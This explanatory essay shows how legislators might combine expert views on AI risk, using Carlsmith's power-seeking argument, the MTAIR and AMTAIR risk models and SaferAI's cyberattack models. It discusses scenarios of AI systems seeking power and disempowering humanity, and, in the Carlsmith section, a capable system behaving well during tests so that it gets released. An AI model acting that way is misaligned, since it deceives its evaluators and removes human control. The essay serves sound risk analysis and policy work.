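# Combining Expert Views on AI Risk into Policy Options for Legislators

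## Why expert advice on AI risk is hard for a legislator to combine

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on outside experts to understand its dangers. These experts disagree about how capable AI systems will become, which harms matter most and what a law could do about them. They also come from research communities with different vocabularies, so two experts can describe the same danger in ways that seem to conflict, or use the same word for different dangers. A legislator who has to vote needs a way to combine their advice.

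*The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, the opening chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, begins with an imaginary senior policy adviser who has twelve reports on her desk and a bill to draft. One report predicts catastrophe within the decade, another calls the fear overblown, and a third proposes technical standards with so many caveats that it recommends almost nothing. She cannot tell where the experts really disagree and where they are "using different words for the same fears". Meyer says this happens daily in government offices, but he cites no actual case. He blames a lack of epistemic infrastructure, meaning shared tools, records and institutions that let many people find, compare and check experts' claims. His own remedy, software that turns papers into risk models, covers only the danger that advanced AI pursues goals contrary to human welfare, while a real adviser would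 also have many reports on discrimination, jobs and fraud.

Suppose the legislator's bill depends on whether to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, meaning examinations by people the developers do not control. This question is the example from here on.

### Four camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps by reading one manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, represents those who fear catastrophe. Its staff argue that an AI more intelligent than people would pursue its own objectives and "will be able to destroy us", and they want governments to build an international "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen represents those who want faster development. He holds that "everything good is downstream of growth" and regards regulators as an obstacle to it.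 The Distributed AI Research Institute represents scholars who are concerned first with present harms and concentrated power. Its researchers want technology "based on community needs, not on market demands", and they defend the right to refuse to build a harmful system.

A fourth camp expects AI to behave like earlier technologies, with gradual effects and visible failures that leave time for correction. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay that sides mostly with the critics of present harms, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks as holding roughly this view. He argues that people will see the great dangers coming and will be able to change course. Ananya Karanam, who analysed a University College London survey of AI researchers, found that they too tended to treat today's systems as "normal technology" and to worry about who uses them and how.

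Manifestos state a position in its strongest form, and no single text represents the views of everyone close to that position. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into camps at all. They point to security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people outside the rich countries, many of whom fit no stereotype, and they note that people on both the political left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously. An adviser can still use the camps as a first guess at a witness's perspective.

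Experts' advice on audits depends on their worldviews, the connected sets of beliefs and values from which they judge AI risk and policy. Someone who expects extinction may find audits far too weak and support them only as a step towards stopping development. An accelerationist might object to the cost and delay. A critic of concentrated power might ask who pays the auditors and whether the people harmed by a system get a hearing. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology may prefer to inspect the hospital or bank that uses it, not the developer. Some beliefs within a worldview matter more to the vote than others. A crux is a belief behind a disagreement that would change a person's conclusion if she changed her mind about it. For example, a supporter of audits may believe that auditors can detect dangerous behaviour before release, and this belief is a crux if she would drop her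 support on learning that they cannot.

### Banning the contested word

A verbal disagreement disappears once both sides state their claims without the contested word, while a substantive disagreement, which is about facts, forecasts, causes or values, remains. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. People can agree about where the man and the squirrel went and still disagree about whether he went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

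Few policy disputes come apart so neatly, because people often cannot define the words they use. Chalmers therefore offers a test that needs no definitions:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence, in the words that remain, about which they still disagree and which forms part of the original dispute. As a rough check, agreement on the new sentence, either way, should bring reasonable parties to agree on the old one.
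3. If they find one, the dispute has substance, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal.

If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they ban that word too and repeat the process. Chalmers calls this procedure a heuristic and admits an exception for words so basic that a language may have no substitute for them. If people whose only moral term is "good" can't use it, they can no longer state a moral disagreement, even though the disagreement is real.

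He also says that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. The adviser therefore has to run the test on her actual witnesses. Agreement can be verbal too, he adds, when people endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it. A coalition built on such a sentence is likely to split when somebody drafts the definitions clause.

Calling a dispute merely verbal implies that the parties should declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. A legislator who wrongly calls a dispute verbal may therefore dismiss a real disagreement. Legislators also can't ignore disputes that really are verbal. Chalmers gives "murder" and "marriage" as examples of words whose meaning has serious consequences once a law contains them.

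### What experts mean by "misuse"

AI researchers who worry about "misuse" often don't say what kind they mean. The University College survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI, and Karanam sorted the answers by hand. About 10 per cent fell under misuse and 11 per cent under malicious use, and nearly a quarter mentioned at least one of misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. Few respondents gave a specific case, so it was often unclear who would do what, or whether they would do it deliberately.

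The survey answers are hard even to sort. Karanam's category of misuse covers "incorrect or inappropriate use", yet her sample answer for it describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds at least as much like malice. Some of the vagueness may come from the format, because people seldom spell out a scenario in a one-line survey answer. The answers are also fairly old, dating from the summer of 2024 according to the survey's report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

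Papers on AI risk define "misuse" differently. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) limits the word to intentional use for harmful ends, which excludes accidents, while *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) includes them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, follows the European Union's AI Act and counts any use outside the purpose the provider intended, whether by a customer, a user or an attacker. In *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors can use techniques for controlling AI output, misuse includes serving "a small number of powerful actors" at the expense of everyone else who uses the system.

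If a pharmacist asks a general chatbot for a dose, against the provider's instructions, and injures a patient by mistake, that is misuse under the 2022 guidance and in the incident study but not under the 2023 definition. *Position* is about a different kind of case, such as a company that trains its chatbot to bury criticism of its owners. This is hard to call misuse under a definition that starts from the provider's intended purpose, since the chatbot does what its provider wanted. An auditor told to "check for misuse" would not know whether to talk to pharmacists, attack the model as a criminal might, or read the company's training instructions.

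When two witnesses disagree about whether audits should concentrate on misuse, an adviser can ask each to restate their view without that word. Suppose one then says that outsiders will extract instructions for weapons from the model, and that auditors should try to do the same. The other says that the company can slant what millions of people read, and that auditors should look for signs of it. If each accepts the other's statement, they disagreed only about the meaning of "misuse", and the bill can list both duties. But the second witness may reply that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine already offers. In that case they disagree about a fact, which was hard to see while both were using the word "misuse", and the adviser can look for evidence.

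### One fear in two vocabularies

The best-known division among experts is between AI ethics, which grew out of work on bias and fairness, and AI safety or alignment, which is about making advanced systems do what people want. The division became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and other researchers objected that the letter neglected harms AI was already causing.

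AI ethics and AI safety researchers both fear machines whose decisions nobody can check. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports this fear throughout its collection of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Ethics researchers write about automated decisions that come with no explanation, or with one that the person affected cannot act on, as when a lender's software refuses a loan. Safety researchers write about "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to read a model's internal workings so that people can monitor and control its behaviour. Without the words "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent", both groups could agree that the system does things that matter and that nobody can correct it because nobody can find out why it does them.

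Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute between the AI alignment and AI ethics communities to a disagreement about one forecast. People in the alignment community generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in the ethics community consider this negligibly likely, if possible at all, in the foreseeable future. The communities also have different values. Alignment research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether bias in current AI systems and a future loss of control might lie on one continuum of people losing power over decisions that affect them, but they leave the question open.

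The two communities seldom discuss any of this with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper for how far it engaged with the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. It placed 95.4 per cent of the papers under "disengagement", a category that includes technical papers with no occasion to mention the other field, so the label does not necessarily mean deliberate refusal. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first. It became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the exact shares deserve some caution. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the two communities have the same goals and differ in method. The adviser could take that view as a reason to try the test, but would still need to run it.

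The term "audit" needs the same treatment. Ethics researchers have long worked on auditing methods such as tests for bias and "model cards", which are short standard descriptions of a model. Safety researchers pursue similar ends through risk assessments and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Yet among the few papers that seriously join the two fields, 13 of 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, compared with 1 of 21 from the ethics side. The gap may mean little because the counts are so small. Either way, the adviser would be wrong to assume that researchers who don't mention "audits" oppose them.

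### An average, a map or a set of options

Once the words are clear, someone still has to combine what the experts think, and the result can take three forms.

The simplest way to combine expert opinions is to ask many experts for a probability or a ranking and report the average, but this hides disagreement. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and five put it at 41 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, a figure that none of them believes and that ten experts in perfect agreement could also have produced. Combined rankings have the same weakness. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, even the most common choice appeared in only about a quarter of the lists of top three concerns. The individual answers may also be unreliable. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist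 Thomas Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis first.

A map of disagreements records the experts' views separately. It lists their claims, shows who accepts each one, and marks the disagreements that lead them to different conclusions. An adviser could learn from a good map that her witnesses disagree about whether auditors can detect dangerous behaviour, and commission a study of that question. If the study were inconclusive, the map would not show how to vote.

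A set of options starts from what legislators can vote on, which is specific measures a government could adopt, such as a duty to undergo audits or to report incidents. The analyst asks how each option would fare under each worldview. An option that does acceptably under all of them is robust, even if it is nobody's favourite. Audits that test for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and that apply only to the largest firms, might qualify. Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and alignment communities support many of the same policy proposals, which gives some hope of finding robust options, though accelerationists would be harder to satisfy.

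### Probability and conditional probability

Maps and options often contain numbers. A probability runs from 0, for the impossible, to 1, for the certain. When an expert gives one for an event that has never happened, it expresses how strongly she believes that it will. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write L for "developers lose control of an AI system within ten years" and C for "a catastrophe follows from that loss of control". Since C cannot happen without L,

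P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L),

where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a worried expert puts the probability of a loss of control, P(L), at 30 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 2 per cent. Both put the probability that a loss of control would end in catastrophe, P(C | L), at 20 per cent, so the overall risk is 6 per cent for the worried expert and 0.4 per cent for the sceptic. They also agree that audits would not change P(L) but would halve P(C | L), because firms would have better emergency plans. A law on audits would then remove 3 percentage points of risk by the worried expert's estimate but only 0.2 by the sceptic's, which may not be enough to justify the expense. Further research on auditing would not bring them together, because they already agree about what audits do and disagree only about P(L).

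## Hand-built models of the AI risk argument: the MTAIR project

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has many steps, and researchers who reject its conclusion often reject different steps. In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of claims that AI alignment researchers disagreed about. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a doctoral student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). Most boxes in the diagram hold a question. The possible answers have arrows leading to further questions, ways AI could fail, and the kinds of research that would then make sense.

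One box covers whether a catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to recognise or anticipate. Researchers who think so tend to want something close to a proof that a system is safe before anyone uses it, while those who disagree can rely more on noticing and correcting mistakes. The answer also affects how much a pre-release audit can achieve.

Cottier and Shah left out claims that nearly everyone in their field accepted, and they warned that the arrows in their diagram stood for evidence, not logical proof. They also included no probabilities, so two researchers could use the diagram to find where they disagreed but not how much the disagreement mattered.

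### Turning the diagram into software

David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and Daniel Eth led the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which Cottier also joined. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the project's introductory page, lists two aims: to map how the cruxes in the debate relate to one another, and to turn the map into software that accepts probabilities and helps with planning.

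The team worked mostly from published arguments. They made each disputed claim a node and drew an arrow wherever learning about one claim should change a person's estimate of another, so the arrows do not necessarily represent causation. Outside researchers commented on drafts, and in 2021 the team published the model in instalments, partly to attract objections.

The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the model's main modules, which are groups of related nodes. The model begins with analogies, such as the evolution of human intelligence, and with people's general expectations about AI. Other modules cover how suddenly AI's abilities might grow and the routes to "high-level machine intelligence", which the team regards as a forerunner and likely cause of AI that transforms society. Another deals with the possibility that training produces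 a system with its own objectives. The model then covers whether safety research could prevent this, and ends with possible failures, including a takeover by one system and a gradual loss of human control.

The software combines probabilities by following the arrows. Take an invented example with three nodes. An expert thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI will act as an agent, meaning that it makes and carries out plans of its own. She puts the chance of a sudden jump in its abilities at 40 per cent if it does and at 10 per cent if it does not. The overall chance of a jump is then

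0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent after a jump and 4 per cent without one, the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 8 per cent. A diagram with a table of such conditional probabilities for every node is a Bayesian network. When an expert gives a range instead of a single number, the software uses the Monte Carlo method, which picks a random value from the range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of results.

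In 2021 the team had mapped the argument but had few numbers to put in the model. One of their posts, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, treats getting figures from experts as a separate task and asks readers how to do it. Building the map had also taken a lot of work. In the *Preface* to his thesis, Meyer calls the method "arduously manual", which is why he wanted language models to do the extraction.

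### Carlsmith's six premises

A much smaller argument did come with numbers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The systems he had in mind outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans, and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

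1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems: 65 per cent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent. They might not be needed if collections of specialised programs can do the same work.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent. Training that penalises visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should expose many problems.
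4. Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina: 65 per cent. Smaller incidents may give people time to respond first.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent. Even after damage on that scale, governments and companies might still regain control.
6. The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95 per cent.

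The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so a reader cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

He considered the original figures unstable too. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood. He also treated 5 per cent as a lower bound, because AI systems could take power in ways that do not fit all six premises.

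Adding premises to an argument also tends to lower the final probability even when the danger is the same, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Carlsmith checked for this by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He did not consider this a strong check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

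### Replacing one premise at a time

An adviser can use the six premises to find a crux. Suppose a legislator will support compulsory audits only if the risk is above 1 per cent. The sceptic in the table is invented. The last column gives the total when one of her figures replaces Carlsmith's and the other five stay the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptic | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 65% | 30% | 2.4% |
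| Strong incentives | 80% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 4.3% |

Only the difficulty of building safe systems brings the total below 1 per cent. If the legislator shares Carlsmith's other views, this premise is a crux for her vote, and evidence about it would be worth paying for. Audits could provide some, though Carlsmith warns that a capable system might behave well during tests in order to be released.

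The same premise is not a crux for the sceptic. Her six figures give a total of about 0.014 per cent. If she accepted Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems and kept her other figures, her total would rise only to about 0.12 per cent, and she would still oppose the audits. An adviser who ran the test only on Carlsmith's figures might therefore commission a study that could change just one of the two votes.

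Testing one premise at a time can also miss a disagreement that depends on two. If the legislator adopts the sceptic's estimates of whether such systems are possible and whether humanity loses power, the total falls to 0.6 per cent, although neither change is enough alone.

The test works only if both people answer the same conditional question. To estimate the chance that humanity loses power, each must assume that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. A witness who thinks that damage very unlikely may lower this estimate too, which counts the same doubt twice.

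The wording of the premises also causes problems. The comments on a later article, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, include notes from a workshop whose participants found "advanced capabilities" too vague and the trillion-dollar threshold a poor fit for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation. Several wanted to split the premise about safe systems in two, because making AI safe might be hard in general even if a careful company manages it, and that company's systems could then help contain a careless competitor's. Two witnesses who both answer "40 per cent" may have different scenarios in mind, so the adviser would need to reword the premise before comparing their numbers.

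### How opinion is spread

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project, turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review his report and give their own probabilities for the premises. Their overall probabilities had a median of 9.15 per cent but varied greatly, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept how he divided the problem.

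The model separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each reviewer's probability expresses how unsure that person is about what will happen. For each of the six premises, the software also fits a curve to the reviewers' answers to describe how much they disagree, then combines the curves. In one version of the result, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17 per cent and about a twentieth above 27 per cent. This shows legislators that a sizeable minority is very worried.

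The middle of the distribution is less trustworthy. Another graph in the article implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 9.15 per cent among the actual reviewers.

Medians are misleading here for a mathematical reason as well. Suppose an argument has two premises, and for each one half the experts say 10 per cent and half say 90 per cent. If the answers to the two premises are unrelated, the four equally common products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their mean is 25 per cent, the same as if everyone had answered 50 per cent to both. More disagreement therefore lowers the median without lowering the mean. When the modellers added increasing spread around Carlsmith's own figures, the median fell from 5 to about 0.75 per cent while the mean hardly moved. They conclude that the fall in risk is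 an illusion for anyone whose decision depends on expected harm, which is calculated from the mean.

Some sceptics distrust long, abstract arguments about the future in general, rather than any particular premise. This distrust also appeared when superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated AI risk with specialists. Users of the model can give this general doubt a weight alongside the six premises. Carlsmith shared some of the doubt himself. He described his scenario as "a very specific way things could go" and noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

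The article's best evidence that a model can settle a policy dispute comes from the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to remove them. According to the modellers, who say they saw such work first-hand, a shared model moved the discussion to specific assumptions and options. Twenty of 22 organisations then agreed on a plan, which the state legislature made law. But the platforms already existed, while nobody can yet inspect the AI systems in Carlsmith's argument.

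### When the structure is wrong

Better numbers do not help if the premises are connected incorrectly. A modeller with experience in health economics made this objection by changing one feature of Carlsmith's argument, which does not account for the order of events. For example, someone might find a reliable way to control AI before a catastrophe happens, or another disaster might come first.

The modeller rebuilt the argument as a simulation of which of three events happens first: an AI catastrophe, which requires Carlsmith's steps to occur, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. The dates and probabilities came from the modeller's survey of people concerned with AI risk, and all the runs assumed that advanced AI arrives before 2070. In each of thousands of runs, the software drew dates from the survey answers and recorded which event came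 first. With the order of events included, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

Part of that fall is not reassuring, because some of the probability moved to other disasters. The race also treats alignment as one discovery that removes all danger, and the modeller admitted to not being an AI expert and to designing parts of the survey badly. The result still shows that a change of structure can matter as much as a change of premise. It also matters for audits, because in Carlsmith's product a law that merely slows down releases has no effect unless someone changes one of the six probabilities. In the race, delay gives researchers more time, and moving the arrival of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

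Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith, objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on six things going wrong, whereas Soares thinks many things have to go right to prevent it. For illustration, if six safeguards were all necessary and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding given that those before it held, the chance of all six holding would be only 53 per cent, leaving a 47 per cent risk of catastrophe. The modellers who built the interactive version reply that people have often survived dangers by muddling through, without a fixed list of safeguards. A legislator who hears two very different estimates should therefore ask each expert what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent catastrophe.

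### Nine models of cyberattack

More recent work starts with cybercrime, a narrower danger that already has a record. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so researchers can estimate the damage without AI and then how much AI adds. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked twenty specialists to estimate how much AI would help a criminal group develop and use malware. It linked their answers to the hardest hacking exercises a model could solve. For models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the estimated gain in the likelihood of success was 5 to 10 per cent.

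The organisation SaferAI then built nine models, presented in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each describes one kind of attacker, target and method, for example an organised group that uses ransomware against a small business. Expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 3 per cent, the total would be $30 million, and if it also doubled the number of attempts, the total would be $60 million. The models keep these effects separate. They also break an attack into stages, since an attacker who gets into a network may still fail to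 gain administrator rights or to reach other machines.

No data set gives the value of each factor for AI of a given ability, so the researchers used two benchmarks as a scale. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The researchers asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a stage with the help of an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the procedure, which resembles a Delphi study, a survey in rounds that lets experts revise their answers. Each expert gives a best guess, a range and a degree of confidence that the range is right. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and the researchers used a Bayesian network to combine the results into a range of possible damage.

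Estimating one scenario took the human experts eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so they did only one. For the other eight, the researchers used language models instead. On the shared scenario, the language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage were more cautious. This single comparison is weak evidence that the language models' estimates for the other eight scenarios are reliable.

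In the scenario with human estimates, in which a group uses ransomware against a small business, expected damage and the uncertainty about it both rose with the AI's ability. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle for attackers than spreading to other machines, but with the best AI of late 2025, spreading was the bigger obstacle. Expected damage followed scores on BountyBench more closely than scores on Cybench, probably because BountyBench is harder and more realistic. That finding is useful for a law on audits because it suggests which tests auditors should run.

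Nuclear regulation shows how the law could use such numbers. In 1975 the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the findings. But operators had to write down their assumptions, and the commission later set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A legislature could in principle set a similar limit on expected damage from AI and have auditors check whether a developer exceeds it.

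The cyberattack models are not ready for that, and SaferAI advises against basing decisions directly on their estimates. Nobody has yet compared them with real incidents. They treat the factors as independent, although criminals would presumably make more attempts once a method started to work. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. One reader of the research suggested that asking the experts directly about total damage might give a better answer. That would take less work, but it would leave no list of assumptions for a hostile witness to attack or an auditor to check. SaferAI has started to apply the method to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It plans to cover loss of control later, for which there is no record of past catastrophes to start from.

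## Language models that turn papers into risk models: the AMTAIR proposal

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, his master's thesis in philosophy and economics at the University of Bayreuth, Meyer (2025) proposes that language models do most of the slow work of building risk models. His software, AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), takes a paper about AI risk and produces a Bayesian network of its argument. It is still a prototype. How much time it saves is hard to say because the thesis gives different estimates of how long it takes to build a model by hand. The *Introduction* says dozens of expert hours, while the next chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, says 200 to 400.

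Meyer believes that AI governance suffers from a "coordination crisis", in which technical researchers, policy specialists and strategists work on the same danger without coordinating their efforts. Risks then go unnoticed where two fields meet, and several teams do the same work. Some measures may even do harm, for example if a safety standard that favours established firms speeds up risky development elsewhere. His evidence is weak. In a table in *Introduction*, he rates the overlap between pairs of research programmes as medium or high, but he does not explain how he arrived at the ratings.

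Meyer's remedy has three parts. Software would extract experts' worldviews from their papers. Links to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would keep the probabilities up to date. Analysts would then test policies on the resulting models. Meyer argues that the parts would be worth much more together than separately, but he built only the extraction software. Linking the models to markets would be difficult because a market question has a deadline and a fixed test for the answer, which claims in a model often lack. For policy testing, he gives a worked example and describes what "an ideal implementation" would do.

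### From a paragraph to an outline

The chapter on the software, *AMTAIR*, explains the procedure with a short made-up passage. According to the passage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, will probably lead to rapid self-improvement. This "intelligence explosion" could produce systems that gather resources and protect themselves. The passage's conclusion is that such power-seeking threatens humanity's existence unless alignment is solved.

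A language model first turns the text into an outline in ArgDown, an existing notation in which each line holds a claim and the indented lines below it hold the reasons for or against. Meyer changes the meaning of the indentation, so that an indented line is a cause of the line above it. With shorter labels, the outline of the passage is:

```
[Catastrophe]
  + [Power-seeking]
    + [Intelligence explosion]
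      + [AGI]
```

This outline omits the condition "without solved alignment", which should have become a second cause of catastrophe, alongside power-seeking. As a result, the diagram contains nothing a legislator could change to see what alignment audits could achieve.

Meyer's first attempt had worse problems. He writes in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that half the claims were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs on the same text gave different structures. He therefore split the task so that a person can correct the outline before the software adds any numbers.

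### From an outline to probabilities

The software next generates a list of questions about the claims' probabilities. A claim with no causes in the diagram needs one probability, while any other claim needs one for every combination of its causes' states. Catastrophe has one cause in the outline above, so it needs two probabilities, one if AI seeks power and one if it does not.

Suppose catastrophe has three causes, which are power-seeking, a failure to solve alignment and the lack of an emergency plan. Each is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An expert has to estimate the chance of catastrophe for each combination, because her estimate for when all three are true doesn't tell us the chance when there is a good emergency plan or when alignment is solved. Subtracting each estimate from 1 gives the chance of no catastrophe. With ten such causes, she would have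 to make 1,024 estimates.

The text seldom states the probabilities the model needs. Meyer's passage has no numbers, only words such as "likely" and "could". He suggests typical values for such phrases, for example 80 to 90 per cent for "highly likely" and 60 to 80 per cent for "probable". Where the text gives no indication, the software is supposed to assume as little as possible, which for a true-or-false claim means 50 per cent. Meyer calls this conservative, though a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking ends in catastrophe is a bold claim.

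It is also unclear where the probabilities come from. The instructions for this step, which Meyer prints in *AMTAIR*, tell the language model to "estimate" them and include the questions and the outline but not the original text. Unless the text was still part of the same conversation, the model had to answer from general knowledge. The problem matters most for Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, the main test case. Carlsmith gave only six probabilities, but the extracted diagram has 23 claims and 29 arrows, and the software generated more than 100 questions about it. Meyer says the language model inferred values where Carlsmith had given none, so a legislator could mistake the model's guesses for Carlsmith's views.

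The answers go into BayesDown, Meyer's own extension of ArgDown. It adds to each claim its possible states, the overall probability of each state and the conditional probabilities. In his sample for the passage, catastrophe has a probability of 65 per cent if AI seeks power, 0.1 per cent if it does not, and 10 per cent overall. The other claims need numbers too. Suppose that AGI has a probability of 50 per cent, that an intelligence explosion follows with 75 per cent and power-seeking with 40 per cent, and that no step can happen without the one before. The chance of power-seeking is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.15, and the chance of catastrophe is

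0.15 × 0.65 + 0.85 × 0.001 ≈ 0.098,

which agrees with the 10 per cent in the sample.

### What a Bayesian network can calculate

Meyer first tried the software on a textbook example about a lawn. The chance of rain is 20 per cent. The sprinkler runs with a probability of 1 per cent if it rains and 40 per cent if it does not. The grass is wet with a probability of 99 per cent after both, 80 per cent after rain alone, 90 per cent after the sprinkler alone and 1 per cent after neither. These seven numbers determine everything else, because the probability of any complete situation is the product of each variable's probability given its causes:

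P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ).

The chance of rain, no sprinkler and wet grass is therefore 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 16 per cent. The probabilities of the four situations in which the grass is wet add up to about 45 per cent. The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes, so someone who sees wet grass should raise their probability of rain from 20 to about 35 per cent.

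The arrows must not form a loop. This makes AI policy awkward to model, because loops are common there. In an arms race, for instance, each country speeds up because the other does.

A legislator mostly wants to know what an action would change, which is different from what can be inferred from an observation. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can be almost sure that it is not raining, because it hardly ever runs in the rain, but switching it on reveals nothing about the weather. To calculate the effect of an action, an analyst deletes the arrows that lead into the variable being changed, sets that variable to the chosen value and recalculates. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the rules for this.

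The difference matters when legislators consider mandatory audits. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and cause a serious incident with 2 per cent of their releases, that the careless half do so with 10 per cent, and that audits have no effect on either group. If 80 per cent of the careful developers volunteer for an audit but only 20 per cent of the careless ones do, incidents follow 3.6 per cent of the audited releases and 8.4 per cent of the others. Audits would look very effective, but a law requiring them for every developer would leave the overall incident rate unchanged at 6 per cent.

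Meyer's example is a law that requires safety certification before release. He lowers the chance that a company releases a misaligned system from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, and reports that existential risk falls from about 5 to about 1.2 per cent. Meyer presents the 70 per cent as part of Carlsmith's model, but it is not one of Carlsmith's six figures. The fall in risk follows mostly from his assumption that certification would be 80 to 90 per cent effective, which he bases on "similar regulations in other domains" without naming any.

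### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some of the numbers in the thesis are inconsistent. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer lists six premises for Carlsmith's argument with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 per cent. Their product is about 6.4 per cent, but the figure printed below them is 5 per cent. The footnotes to the same list give different premises, with probabilities that multiply to about 4.5 per cent, and neither set of probabilities matches Carlsmith's.

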